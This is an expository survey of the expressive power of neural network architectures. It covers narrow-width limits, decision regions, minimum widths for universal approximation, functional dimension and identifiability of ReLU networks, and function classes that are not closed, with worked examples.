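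Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, prove that no network of width 3 with continuous monotonic activations can compute such a function. They follow the rings through the layers:

- An invertible weight matrix deforms the whole space, so the rings stay linked.
- A non-decreasing activation σ can act gradually, by moving each coordinate from t to σ(t) in a straight line. Two different coordinates never change order on the way, so the rings cannot pass through each other. A decreasing activation only adds a reflection.
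- A singular matrix flattens the space along some direction. If the flattened rings did not meet, we could slide one ring along that direction until it was far from the other without any collision, which is impossible for linked rings. So they do meet, and no later layer can separate the points where they do.

The output unit needs the two rings on opposite sides of a plane, and linked rings can never be in that position.

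Ren and Lim also trained networks of width 3 to classify points by which of the two rings they were sampled near. In 30 runs at each of several depths, plain ReLU networks never classified more than 92.8% of the test points correctly. With GELU, a smooth activation that falls slightly before it rises, the best runs reached 100%. Such an activation can fold the space, as |x| does, and so separate the rings.

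### When decision regions must be connected or unbounded

A classifier usually has one output for each class and chooses the class with the largest output. A class's decision region is the set of inputs for which the classifier chooses that class. Two theorems restrict these regions for networks with n inputs. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, give conditions under which every region is connected. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, give weaker conditions under which every component of a region is unbounded.

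| | Regions are connected | Components are unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Widths of the hidden layers | at most n, never increasing from one layer to the next | at most n |
| Number of classes | any | at most n |
| Weight matrices of the hidden layers | full rank | any |
| Activation | continuous, strictly increasing, taking every real value | continuous and strictly monotonic, or ReLU |

Leaky ReLU, which returns t for positive t and a small multiple αt for negative t, satisfies the conditions on both lists. The sigmoid takes only values between 0 and 1, so the theorem on connected regions covers it only for networks with one hidden layer. In that case, Nguyen and colleagues can drop the condition on the activation's range. They left the case of deeper networks open.

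The proof works backwards from the output. The last hidden layer's outputs that lead to a given class form an intersection of half-spaces, which is connected. The preimage of a connected set is also connected under a one-to-one activation that takes every real value, and under a full-rank matrix that does not increase the dimension.

If we drop any one of the other conditions, a region can fall apart. Nguyen and colleagues give three examples with two inputs and two classes:

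- **ReLU.** With two hidden layers of two ReLU units, one region consists of the points where ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) < 1 and those where y > 2·ReLU(x) + 4.
- **Low rank.** If two leaky ReLU units both ignore y, a region can consist of the points with x < −1 and those with x > 1.
- **Increasing width.** With a hidden layer of one leaky ReLU unit followed by a layer of two, a region can consist of the points with x + y > 2 and those with x + y < −4.

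In all three examples, both parts are unbounded, as the theorem of Beise and colleagues requires. The theorem would be false without its limit on the number of classes. For example, a network with two inputs, no hidden layers and the four outputs 0, −x, −y and x + y − 1 has a bounded decision region, because the first output is the largest only inside a triangle.

A connected region can still look disconnected in the part of the input space that contains the data, because the connection may run outside that part. The connection may also pass through inputs that belong to another class. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units to distinguish nearly upright images of the digit 1 from images tilted by 15 to 20 degrees to either side. By the theorem, the region for tilted digits must be connected. The researchers found a path from a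 left-tilted to a right-tilted digit along which the network classified every sampled image as tilted, including images that looked upright.

The limit on width shows up in experiments when one class of data surrounds another. Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks with up to ten hidden layers to separate two concentric spheres in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. Only networks wider than the number of inputs ever classified every test point correctly. But on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, networks much narrower than the 784 inputs could fit the training data perfectly. Contours can always run between a finite set of points, so fitting those points does not require a closed level set.

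### The smallest width that can approximate everything

The pyramid has a counterpart for any number n of inputs, so networks of width n cannot approximate every continuous function. Hanin and Sellke prove that ReLU networks with one output can do so on any bounded region if their width is n + 1. In their construction, n units in each layer carry the inputs forward, after a shift that keeps them positive. The remaining unit stores a running value v, and each layer replaces v with max(v, ℓ) or min(v, ℓ) for some affine function ℓ of the inputs. One ReLU unit is enough to compare v with ℓ, because the next layer can recompute ℓ from the inputs. A long enough sequence of these steps approximates any continuous function. For a function on the unit cube whose slope is at most 1, an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ⁺¹ layers.

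These results concern the largest error at any point. If only the average error matters, the network can leave a narrow tunnel through which the contours escape to infinity. The error in the tunnel is large, but the tunnel can be as thin as we like. A smaller width is then often enough. Cai (2022), in *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation*, found the exact value for leaky ReLU, and Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, found it for ReLU. Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, treated the largest error for leaky ReLU. With n inputs and p outputs, the minimum widths are:

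| Activation | Error | Domain | Minimum width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one output | largest | bounded | n + 1 |
| ReLU | average | a cube | max(n, p, 2) |
| ReLU | average | the whole space | max(n + 1, p) |
| Leaky ReLU | average | bounded | max(n, p, 2) |
| Leaky ReLU | largest | bounded | max(n, p) + Δ |

The correction Δ, which depends on n and p, is the number of extra dimensions that one-to-one maps need to approximate every continuous map. With one output, Δ is 1 and the minimum width is n + 1, according to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). With one input and two outputs, the network's output traces a curve in the plane. If the curve crosses itself, as a figure eight does, every sufficiently close curve crosses itself too. Two leaky ReLU units per layer can only deform a line in the plane without creating crossings, so the network needs width 3. With one input and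 three outputs, a tiny shift removes any crossing, so width 3 is again enough and Δ is 0.

More recent work extends these results to other activations:

- Ren and Lim show that with one output, every continuous monotonic activation needs width at least n + 1 to make the largest error small.
- Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, prove that width max(2n + 1, p) is enough for ELU and SELU, two variants of ReLU with a curved negative part. When p = 2n, this is the exact minimum.
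- *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) extends the formula max(n, p, 2) for average error to a broad class of activations that includes the sigmoid.

Networks with polynomial activations can also approximate every continuous function if their depth is unlimited, and a width of n + p + 2 is enough. With only one hidden layer, they cannot do this at any width. For ReLU networks with several outputs, the minimum width needed to make the largest error arbitrarily small is only partly known. Hanin and Sellke place it between n + 1 and n + p, and Kim and colleagues show that it is at least p + 1 when n < p ≤ 2n.

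### How skip connections remove the limit

The limit disappears if skip connections carry the inputs to every layer. Three hidden layers of one unit each can then compute the pyramid:

u = ReLU(−x), v = ReLU(−y), output = ReLU(1 − x − y − 2u − 2v).

This works because x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|. Each layer has only one unit, but the last layer receives four numbers: x, y, u and v. In a strictly layered network, each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it, so carrying x and y forward would take extra units.

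Hanin and Sellke point out that with skip connections, one can turn any hidden layer "on its side". Each of its k units becomes a separate layer, connected directly to the inputs and the output. The new network has width 1 and computes the same function. By the universal approximation theorem, ReLU networks of width 1 with skip connections can therefore approximate every continuous function on a bounded region.

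Residual networks use a more limited kind of skip connection. Each block takes a list of numbers h and returns h + g(h), where g is a small network called the branch. The length of the list is the block width. With a block width of 2 and a single ReLU unit in each branch, three blocks can compute the pyramid:

1. The first block adds 2·ReLU(−x) to x, which gives |x|.
2. The second adds 2·ReLU(−y) to y, which gives |y|.
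3. The third subtracts ReLU(|x| + |y| − 1) from the first number. The two numbers then add up to the smaller of |x| + |y| and 1.

The output is 1 minus their sum. The first two blocks fold the plane, which a layer with invertible weights and a one-to-one activation cannot do.

Lin and Jegelka (2018) showed in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* that one-unit branches are enough to make the average error arbitrarily small when there is one output. Zhou, Zhou and Yang (2026) extended this to p outputs in *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks* and found that the minimum block width is max(n, p). For the largest error, they proved that a block width of n + p is enough and that at least max(n, p) is necessary. With one output, this leaves open whether the minimum is n or n + 1.

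Folding works only if the branch is strong enough. If g always changes by less than its input does, h + g(h) is one-to-one, and the block just deforms the space again. The branch 2·ReLU(−x) avoids this because its slope reaches 2 in magnitude. In *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026) prove that, with smooth, sigmoid-like activations and bounded weights, a residual network no wider than its input cannot have a peak if its branches are too weak or too strong compared with the skip connections. If they are too strong, the network behaves almost like one without skip connections. When they trained residual networks of width 2 to separate a disc from a surrounding ring, standard starting weights usually gave a closed boundary, while starting weights closer to zero left a tunnel through the ring.

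## How many degrees of freedom a ReLU architecture has

The widths of a ReLU network also limit the number of independent ways in which its function can vary.

### Reordering and rescaling

Reordering the units in a hidden layer of a ReLU network doesn't change the function the network computes. Neither does rescaling a unit, because ReLU(ct) = c · ReLU(t) for every c > 0. Nurisso and colleagues point out that rescaling involves only one unit and its connections, so it preserves the function in any architecture, layered or not.

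A layer of w units has only w! orderings, so reordering does not affect the dimension. Because of rescaling, the dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, the same upper bound as for polynomial networks.

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 3 · 3 = 9 weights and biases in its hidden layer and 4 at its output. Subtracting one for each hidden unit gives an upper bound of 13 − 3 = 10 degrees of freedom. The network reaches this bound because its function usually bends along three lines, and we can choose two numbers for the position of each line, one for the change of slope across it, and a constant for the whole function.

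Ten numbers do not describe every function that bends along three lines. We could add any linear function without changing the creases, which would take two more numbers. The network has no such freedom, because each unit is zero on one side of its line. For example, it can compute

S(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y),

but not S(x, y) + 0.5x, which bends along the same lines by the same amounts. Each line needs its own unit, so all we can still choose is the side on which each unit is active. Since ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t, these choices can only add or subtract x, y or x + y. A fourth hidden unit solves the problem, because ReLU(x) + 0.5x = 1.5 · ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(−x).

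### Functional dimension

The number of degrees of freedom can differ from one choice of weights to another. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) calls this number the functional dimension and defines it using a matrix that contains the derivative of each output, at each input in a finite set, with respect to each weight. The functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have for any finite set of inputs at which the derivatives exist. Reaching that rank never requires more inputs than there are weights.

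Take the network v · ReLU(wx + b) + d with w = 2, b = −2, v = 1 and d = 0. Its derivatives at four inputs are:

| Input x | with respect to w | with respect to b | with respect to v | with respect to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last row is twice the third minus the second, so the rank is 3. The columns are also dependent, since 2 times the first, minus 2 times the second, minus the third is zero. This relation comes from the rescaling symmetry, in which w and b grow in proportion while v shrinks. Each hidden unit contributes one such relation, which gives the same upper bound as before.

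### Units that never switch on

A unit in the second hidden layer or later can be inactive for every input. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output. It has 15 weights and biases and four hidden units, so the ceiling is 11. Let a and b be the outputs of the first layer, and let one second-layer unit compute

ReLU(−a − b − 1).

Since a and b are never negative, this unit always returns 0, and it still does after any small change to its weights. Its two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore have no effect. The remaining network has 11 weights and biases and three hidden units, so the functional dimension is at most 8.

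Units that are inactive everywhere are common in narrow networks with random weights. If positive and negative values are equally likely, a second-layer unit with two incoming weights has a 1/8 probability that both weights and its bias are negative, which makes it inactive everywhere. In a layer of two such units, the probability that at least one is inactive everywhere is therefore at least 23%. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues calculate that the lower bound on the probability of having at least one inactive unit is about 5% for ten layers of width ten and less than 0.02% for twenty layers of width twenty.

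The functional dimension can also drop when a later unit is off wherever an earlier one is on, because the earlier unit then has no effect on the output. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues compare two choices of weights for a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, where ReLU is applied to the output too. With the first choice, the function has two corners, two independent slopes and a free height, so its functional dimension is 5. With the second, the output unit is off wherever the first hidden unit is on, which leaves only one corner and one slope, so the functional dimension is 2.

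### Reading the weights off the creases

Grillo and Montúfar prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer attains the maximum possible dimension, which is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Petersen and Zech's sample network has 57 parameters and 11 hidden units, so its dimension is 57 − 11 = 46. None of these ReLU architectures is defective, as some polynomial architectures are.

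They also prove that each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable weights, which the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. The proof recovers the weights from the places where creases cross. Suppose the first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(y + 5), the second computes p = ReLU(b − a − 5) and q = ReLU(a + 1), and the output is p + 2q. Near the origin this equals

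ReLU(y − ReLU(x)) + 2 · ReLU(x) + 2.

One crease is the line x = 0. The other runs along y = 0 to the left of that line and along y = x to the right. A first-layer crease cannot bend, so the straight crease must come from the earlier layer and the bent one from the later layer. We can also work out a weight from the bend. The weighted sum of p is y on the left and y − x on the right, so if b has weight 1 in that sum, a must have weight −1.

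In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used such crossings to recover networks layer by layer. Their method requires that the creases of adjacent layers cross and that the crossings remain visible in the output. Grillo and Montúfar construct weights for which every unit's crease crosses those of all units in the next layer. They also keep at least one unit of each layer active throughout a region containing the crossings, so that no later layer hides them. Small changes to the weights preserve both properties.

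The creases alone leave one ambiguity, since a crease in the last hidden layer does not show on which side its unit is active. The function S is an example. It also equals

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y),

because the three linear functions x, y and −x − y add up to zero. Almost any change to the weights destroys this coincidence. Grillo and Montúfar call weights generic if they avoid a finite list of such coincidences, and almost all weights are generic. Non-generic weights could still compute the same function as generic ones, but they form a set of lower dimension, so their functions cannot fill the class. Removing those functions leaves an open set of weights that the function determines completely.

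*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) had already covered architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar note that the earlier construction does not seem to guarantee that the crossings remain visible. Experiments with random weights in the 2023 paper suggest that the probability of having only the two standard symmetries falls towards 0 as depth increases and rises towards 1 as width increases. Nobody knows exactly how large the set of identifiable weights is. For architectures with a hidden layer of only one unit, nobody knows whether identifiable weights always exist, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have none.

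### Redundancy without a superfluous unit

Grillo and Montúfar show that a network's weights can have extra freedom even when every unit is necessary. This can happen in architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two inputs and at least two outputs, where each hidden layer has at least two units and the last has at least four.

If two units in the last hidden layer have positive incoming weights and biases, they are always on, because their inputs are never negative. Each then computes a linear function of the previous layer, plus a constant. As in a linear network, we can multiply their incoming weights and biases by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity and their outgoing weights by its inverse. The matrix has four degrees of freedom, and rescaling the two units accounts for two of them. The other two are new directions in which the weights can move without changing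 the function.

These functions therefore form a set with two dimensions fewer than the whole class. Removing any hidden unit from the architecture would lower the dimension of the class by at least three, so smaller architectures can compute only a lower-dimensional subset of these functions. For an open set of weights, no smaller architecture can compute the same function, even though the weights have two redundant directions.

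Redundancy can also arise from how layers fit together. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

### Trading depth for width requires exact cancellation

The crossings also constrain the network's depth. If one crease bends where it crosses another, the bending crease's unit must be in a later layer than the other crease's unit in any generic network that computes the function. A chain of k creases, each bending at the previous one, therefore needs at least k hidden layers. Grillo and Montúfar conclude that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units per hidden layer has an open set of weights whose functions no shallower network of any width can compute with generic weights.

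This does not contradict the theorem that two hidden layers can compute every piecewise linear function, because the two-layer networks may have non-generic weights. Their units can produce creases that cancel exactly. The same thing happens on a small scale in

max(0, x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − ReLU(x)).

In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − ReLU(x)), the two copies of ReLU(x) cancel when y is larger than ReLU(x), and the output is y. Multiplying the first term by 1.01 makes a faint crease appear along the positive half of the y-axis. In the original network, the crease along the negative half of the y-axis comes from the first layer. ReLU(x + ReLU(y − x)) computes the same function, but its first layer produces the crease along x = y > 0 instead. When cancellation is possible, the function therefore doesn't determine which crease comes from the first layer.

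The result holds for an open set of deep networks but not for all of them. If every unit in the second of two hidden layers has positive weights and a positive bias, those units are always active, so a network with one hidden layer can compute the same function.

### Turning one network into another

Reordering and rescaling never change the number of layers, but networks of different depths can compute the same function. For every real x,

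ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

with two hidden layers on the left and one on the right. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a set of rules that accounts for all such coincidences. Łukasiewicz logic allows every truth value between 0 and 1 and defines

- "not x" as 1 − x
- "x or y" as min(1, x + y)
- "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1).

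Every formula in this logic defines a piecewise linear function with integer coefficients. Robert McNaughton proved the converse for functions from the unit cube to the interval from 0 to 1. ReLU networks with integer weights and biases compute exactly the same functions, and Zhang and Bölcskei translate each non-degenerate network into a formula, unit by unit. Chen Chung Chang proved that if two formulas always have the same value, a fixed list of axioms can turn one into the other in finitely many steps. Two such networks therefore agree on the unit cube exactly when the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's. With additional axioms, the same holds for rational and real weights.

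Some axioms correspond to familiar symmetries. Swapping x and y in "x or y" reorders units, and the additional axioms for real weights include rescaling. Others relate units in several layers. One axiom states that "(x and not y) or y" equals "(y and not x) or x". In terms of ReLU this becomes

y + ReLU(x − y) = x + ReLU(y − x),

and both sides are max(x, y). Networks with the activation tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, have no symmetries that span several layers. All their redundancy comes from reordering units and from the identity tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

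The axioms are rules for rewriting a network, so they do not directly list all networks that compute a function. They also do not make equality easy to check, since the NP-completeness result of Stargalla and colleagues still applies.

### Equations on the outputs at fixed data points

The outputs of a ReLU network at particular data points can satisfy polynomial equations, much as the coefficients of a polynomial network do. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, find such equations by fixing the data points and specifying which units are active at each. If there are no biases and the same units are active at all the points, the network multiplies every input by the same matrix, whose rank is at most the smallest number of active units in any layer. When the outputs are arranged as the columns of a matrix, every square submatrix with more rows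 than this number must therefore have determinant zero.

Take two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with only the first hidden unit active. If this unit returns h at one data point and h′ at another, and its outgoing weights are v₁ and v₂, the outputs are (v₁h, v₂h) and (v₁h′, v₂h′). Their determinant is

v₁h · v₂h′ − v₁h′ · v₂h = 0.

If the outputs at the first point are 2 and 4, and the first output at the second point is 5, the second output must be 10. The values −5 and −10 at the second point also satisfy the equation, but the network cannot produce them because h and h′ must both be positive, so a full description also needs inequalities. With biases, the rank limit applies to differences between outputs, so with one active unit the outputs at three data points lie on a line.

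When different units are active at different points, the equations connect several matrices. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, find all of them for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, provided that the activation patterns are connected by switching one unit at a time and every unit switches somewhere. Three kinds of equation generate the rest:

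- Switching a given unit on always changes the matrix by the same amount, whichever other units are active.
- The matrix for any pattern is the sum of the changes for its active units.
- Each change has rank at most one, so its 2 × 2 determinants are zero.

The first kind expresses algebraically why one hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x, y), whose slope changes along only half of each line. The second kind excludes S(x, y) + 0.5x. For instance, where x > 0, y < 0 and x + y > 0, only the first unit of S is active, so the slope of S in the x-direction is 1, which equals the change in that slope across the line x = 0. Adding 0.5x raises the slope to 1.5 but leaves the change at 1. The third kind does not constrain a network with one output, because the matrices involved have only one row.

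With n inputs, m hidden units and p outputs, the matrices that satisfy these equations form a set of dimension m(n + p − 1), because a matrix of rank one has n + p − 1 degrees of freedom. This equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Finkel and colleagues prove that the functional dimension has the same value for almost all weights. If no two hidden units share a crease and every hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight, the functional dimension is lower by n − 1 for each unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Small changes to such a unit's incoming weights don't change the function, so the unit contributes only the p degrees of freedom of its outgoing weights.

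## Functions an architecture can approach but not compute

A polynomial equation that holds for every function in a class also holds for the limits of those functions. It therefore cannot rule out a function that an architecture can approximate to any accuracy but cannot compute exactly. Such functions exist for many architectures of fixed width and depth.

A function class is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Whether a sequence converges depends on how we measure the distance between two functions. The two main measures here are the largest error anywhere on a bounded region and the mean-square error, which averages the squared error over the region.

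If a network is trained to match a function that its architecture can approach but not compute, the error can be made as small as we like but never zero, so no choice of weights is best. If the activation function is continuous, the weights must also grow without bound as the error approaches zero. If they stayed within fixed limits, some sequence of weights with error shrinking to zero would converge to a final list of weights. Because a network's function then depends continuously on its weights, that list would compute the target exactly, which the architecture cannot do. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender use this argument in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) to help explain why weights sometimes explode during training.

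### Three missing limits

Consider a linear network with inputs x and y, two hidden units and two outputs. The first hidden unit receives both inputs, but the second receives only y. The first output receives only the first hidden unit, and the second output receives both hidden units. The network therefore multiplies its input by an upper-triangular matrix and then by a lower-triangular one.

This network cannot swap its inputs. To return y, the first output would need the first hidden unit to be a multiple of y. Neither hidden unit would then depend on x, so the second output could not return x. But for any ε other than 0, the hidden units can compute p = εx + y and q = y, and the outputs can be

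p = εx + y and (p − q)/ε = x.

This is the matrix with rows (ε, 1) and (1, 0), which tends to the swap as ε shrinks, while the weight 1/ε grows.

The second example uses two cubing units:

((x + εy)³ − x³) / (3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3.

For ε > 0, two cubing units can compute ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε), which differs from x²y by at most ε + ε²/3 when x and y lie between −1 and 1. They cannot compute x²y itself, because it is zero along two lines and a nonzero weighted sum of two such cubes is zero along only one. Three cubing units can compute it as ⅙(x + y)³ − ⅙(x − y)³ − ⅓y³. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (Lim, Michałek and Qi, 2019) compares the lack of a best network to the known problem that some tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several indices, have no best approximation of a given rank.

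In the third example, two ReLU units compute

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ε)) / ε,

which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between 0 and ε, and then stays there. On the interval from −1 to 1, its mean-square error as an approximation to a step from 0 to 1 is ε/6. No ReLU network computes the step, because every function it computes is continuous. For the same reason, the largest error never falls below ½, so the step is a missing limit only for the mean-square error.

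All three networks use large weights to magnify the difference between two nearly equal numbers. But large weights do not always mean that the architecture cannot compute the limit. Three ReLU units can compute a tent of height 1/n with slopes of n and −n. As n grows, these tents approach the zero function, which the architecture can compute, but their steep slopes require large weights. Petersen and colleagues prove that similar sequences exist for every non-affine activation with bounded slope, provided the first hidden layer has at least three units. Two functions can therefore be nearly equal even when no weights that compute one are close to any weights that compute the other.

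### Which activations leave limits out

Petersen and colleagues prove that no common activation gives a class of functions that is closed under mean-square error, at any depth. Their theorem covers networks with one output and at least two units in the last hidden layer, or at least one if the activation is bounded. The proof uses networks that approximate a step function, so it requires a continuous activation. Threshold units can compute steps exactly, and the class of functions computed by a single hidden layer of them is closed.

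For the largest error, the classes of most smooth activations are still not closed:

- The softplus activation is ln(1 + eᵗ). One unit can compute ln(1 + eⁿˣ)/n, which is never more than 0.7/n away from ReLU(x). But softplus networks are smooth, so they cannot compute ReLU's corner.
- With the sigmoid σ, the function 4(σ(εx) − ½)/ε tends to x on any bounded interval. Sigmoid networks are analytic, so one that equalled x on an interval would equal it everywhere, but their outputs are bounded.
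- The exponential linear unit returns t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 otherwise. Magnified differences of two such units tend to its derivative, which has a corner, whereas these networks have continuous derivatives.

Mahan, King and Cloninger prove in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) that many classes of networks are still not closed when the distance also includes errors in the derivatives, although they become closed if the weights are bounded.

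With ReLU, the magnified difference tends to a step, which continuous functions cannot approach if the largest error must tend to zero. Petersen and colleagues proved that the set of functions a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output can compute is closed when error is measured by its largest value on a cube. They conjectured the same for every depth.

### Why the average of two networks may need a larger one

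A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) each need one hidden unit, but their average has two corners and needs two. Petersen and colleagues prove that this happens for every fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer, unless the activation is a polynomial. (They assume that the activation has bounded slope on every bounded interval.)

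Scaling a network's output weights can multiply its function by any number. If the class of functions an architecture can compute were also convex, it would contain the average of any two members f and g, and therefore their sum. It would then be a vector space whose dimension is at most the number of weights and biases. But if the activation is not a polynomial, the class contains infinitely many linearly independent functions, such as shifted copies of one another, so it is not convex. With a polynomial activation, the class can be convex. For example, with one input, one hidden layer and the activation tᵐ, the class is convex exactly when the layer has at least m units.

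For ReLU and sigmoid networks, the set of functions within any fixed distance of the class is not convex either. If f and g are in the class and their average is at distance δ > 0 from it, then 1,000f and 1,000g are also in the class, and their average is at distance 1,000δ. A large enough multiplier makes this distance exceed any fixed error.

### Sparse wiring

The triangular network leaves out some connections, as do many networks that engineers prune to save memory and time. In *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023) prove that if the set of functions a linear network can compute is not closed, neither is the set for the ReLU network with the same connections. This holds when the distance between functions is their largest difference on any bounded region with an interior. It also holds on some finite set of inputs, so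 for some finite data set no choice of weights gives the best fit.

Le and colleagues tested for this effect in training by teaching a network to reverse the order of its 100 inputs. The network had triangular wiring, 100 hidden ReLU units and 100 outputs. Its weights diverged during training. Adding a penalty on large weights kept them bounded but raised the training error.

Such wirings are not rare. Le and colleagues drew random wirings for networks of this size and tested them for patterns resembling the triangular one. When each layer kept at most 20% of its connections, most of the wirings contained such a pattern. The test can miss other non-closed classes. An algorithm can decide whether the class is closed for any linear network, but its running time grows doubly exponentially. A standard solver handled the triangular network with two inputs but did not finish with three.

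A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output has a best fit to every finite data set, whatever its wiring, under the usual measures of regression error. With two outputs, a best fit may not exist even if the network is fully connected. Lim and colleagues constructed six data points for which a network with two hidden units and two outputs has no best fit. Yet Le and colleagues proved that the set of functions a fully connected network with one hidden layer can compute on a cube is closed for any number of outputs, if the distance between two functions is their largest difference on the cube. The two results are compatible because the error on a finite data set is measured only at the data points.

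### What survives in a limit of ReLU networks

A fixed ReLU architecture can approach only functions of limited complexity. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, measures a function's complexity by the number of convex sets needed to cover the input space so that the function is affine on each. A function computed by a network with s hidden units needs at most 2ˢ sets. If a function needs more than k sets, its values at finitely many points are enough to prove it, and any function with nearly the same values at those points also needs more than k. Therefore, if every function in a convergent sequence needs at most k sets, so does the limit. Every continuous limit of functions computed by a fixed ReLU architecture is thus piecewise linear, which excludes parabolas.

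With one hidden layer and one output, the limit also stays in the class. As the networks converge, several creases may merge into one. The change of slope is constant along the merged crease, so a single unit can produce it. The limit may also contain an affine term, and Lindsey shows that the leftover units are always enough to compute it.

Lindsey's theorem covers the whole input space, using a distance that divides the error at each point x by 1 + |x|. This distance still penalizes errors far from the origin. For example, ReLU(x + m) − m equals x for all x ≥ −m, so as m grows it converges to x on every bounded interval. But one ReLU unit cannot compute x on the whole line, and in Lindsey's distance the sequence stays at distance 1 from x. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) proves a similar result for distances that include errors in the slope.

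### A limit that widths 3 and 2 cannot compute

In October 2026, Lindsey disproved the conjecture that ReLU classes are closed at every depth. The counterexample has two inputs, hidden layers of widths 3 and 2, and one output. Claude Opus 5.5 found it in a search that took over an hour, after Lindsey had chosen the architecture and explained what kind of cancellation to look for.

The first layer computes

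u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(y) and u₃ = ReLU(x + y).

Now let

g = u₁ + u₂ − u₃, h₁ = −4u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃ and h₂ = −2u₁ + 4u₂,

and let the network return

ReLU(Mg + h₁) − ReLU(Mg + h₂)

for some large M. If x and y have the same sign, g is zero and M has no effect. If they have opposite signs, g is positive, so for large enough M both units are on and Mg cancels, leaving h₁ − h₂. The limit L is therefore:

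| Region | L(x, y) |
|---|---|
| x > 0 and 0 < y < x/2 | 0 |
| x > 0 and x/2 < y < 2x/3 | 2x − 4y |
| x > 0 and y > 2x/3 | −y |
| x < 0 and y > −x | 2x − y |
| x < 0 and 0 < y < −x | −3y |
| x < 0 and y < 0 | 0 |
| x > 0 and y < −x | −2x |
| x > 0 and −x < y < 0 | 2y |

The error is at most 4/(M − 2) times the distance from the origin. With M = 1,002, it is at most 0.004 on the disc of radius 1.

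L has creases along the full lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0, and along two rays in the first quadrant, y = x/2 and y = 2x/3. To prove that the architecture cannot compute L, Lindsey looks at a small neighbourhood of the origin. There, a unit with a positive input at the origin stays on and acts as a linear unit, and one with a negative input stays off, so it is enough to rule out networks without biases whose hidden units are either ReLU or linear.

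Suppose first that all three first-layer units are ReLU:

1. Take a point on one of the three full lines, and its opposite point. If no first-layer crease passes through them, each first-layer unit is on at no more than one of the two points. At one of them, at most one unit is on. The first layer then passes on a single non-negative number, which the rest of the network can only multiply by a constant, so there is no crease at that point. But L has a crease at both, so the three lines must be the first-layer creases.
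2. None of these lines enters the first quadrant. The rays y = x/2 and y = 2x/3 must therefore be the creases of the two second-layer units.
3. Below y = x/2 in this quadrant, L is zero. Two units with different creases cannot cancel throughout a region, so both must be off there.
4. Their inputs are still negative on the positive x-axis, so both units stay off just below it. But L equals 2y there, which is a contradiction.

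If some first-layer unit is linear, the first layer has at most two creases. Lindsey reduces this case to two arrangements by counting rays and comparing slopes. In one, the creases are x + y = 0 and y = 2x/3. To produce L just below y = 2x/3, the second-layer units must receive −2y and 4y − 2x, up to rescaling. Just above it, they must receive y and −2x, in some order. But crossing a first-layer crease can change each input's slope only in the direction perpendicular to the crease, so −2y cannot become either y or −2x. A similar comparison of slopes rules out the other arrangement.

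Moving the construction to another point gives a missing limit on every closed and bounded region with an interior. One more unit in the second layer is enough to compute L exactly:

L = ReLU(2u₁ − 3u₂) − ReLU(2u₁ − 4u₂) − ReLU(2u₁ + 3u₂ − 2u₃).

As with x²y, two units can approach the function and three can compute it.

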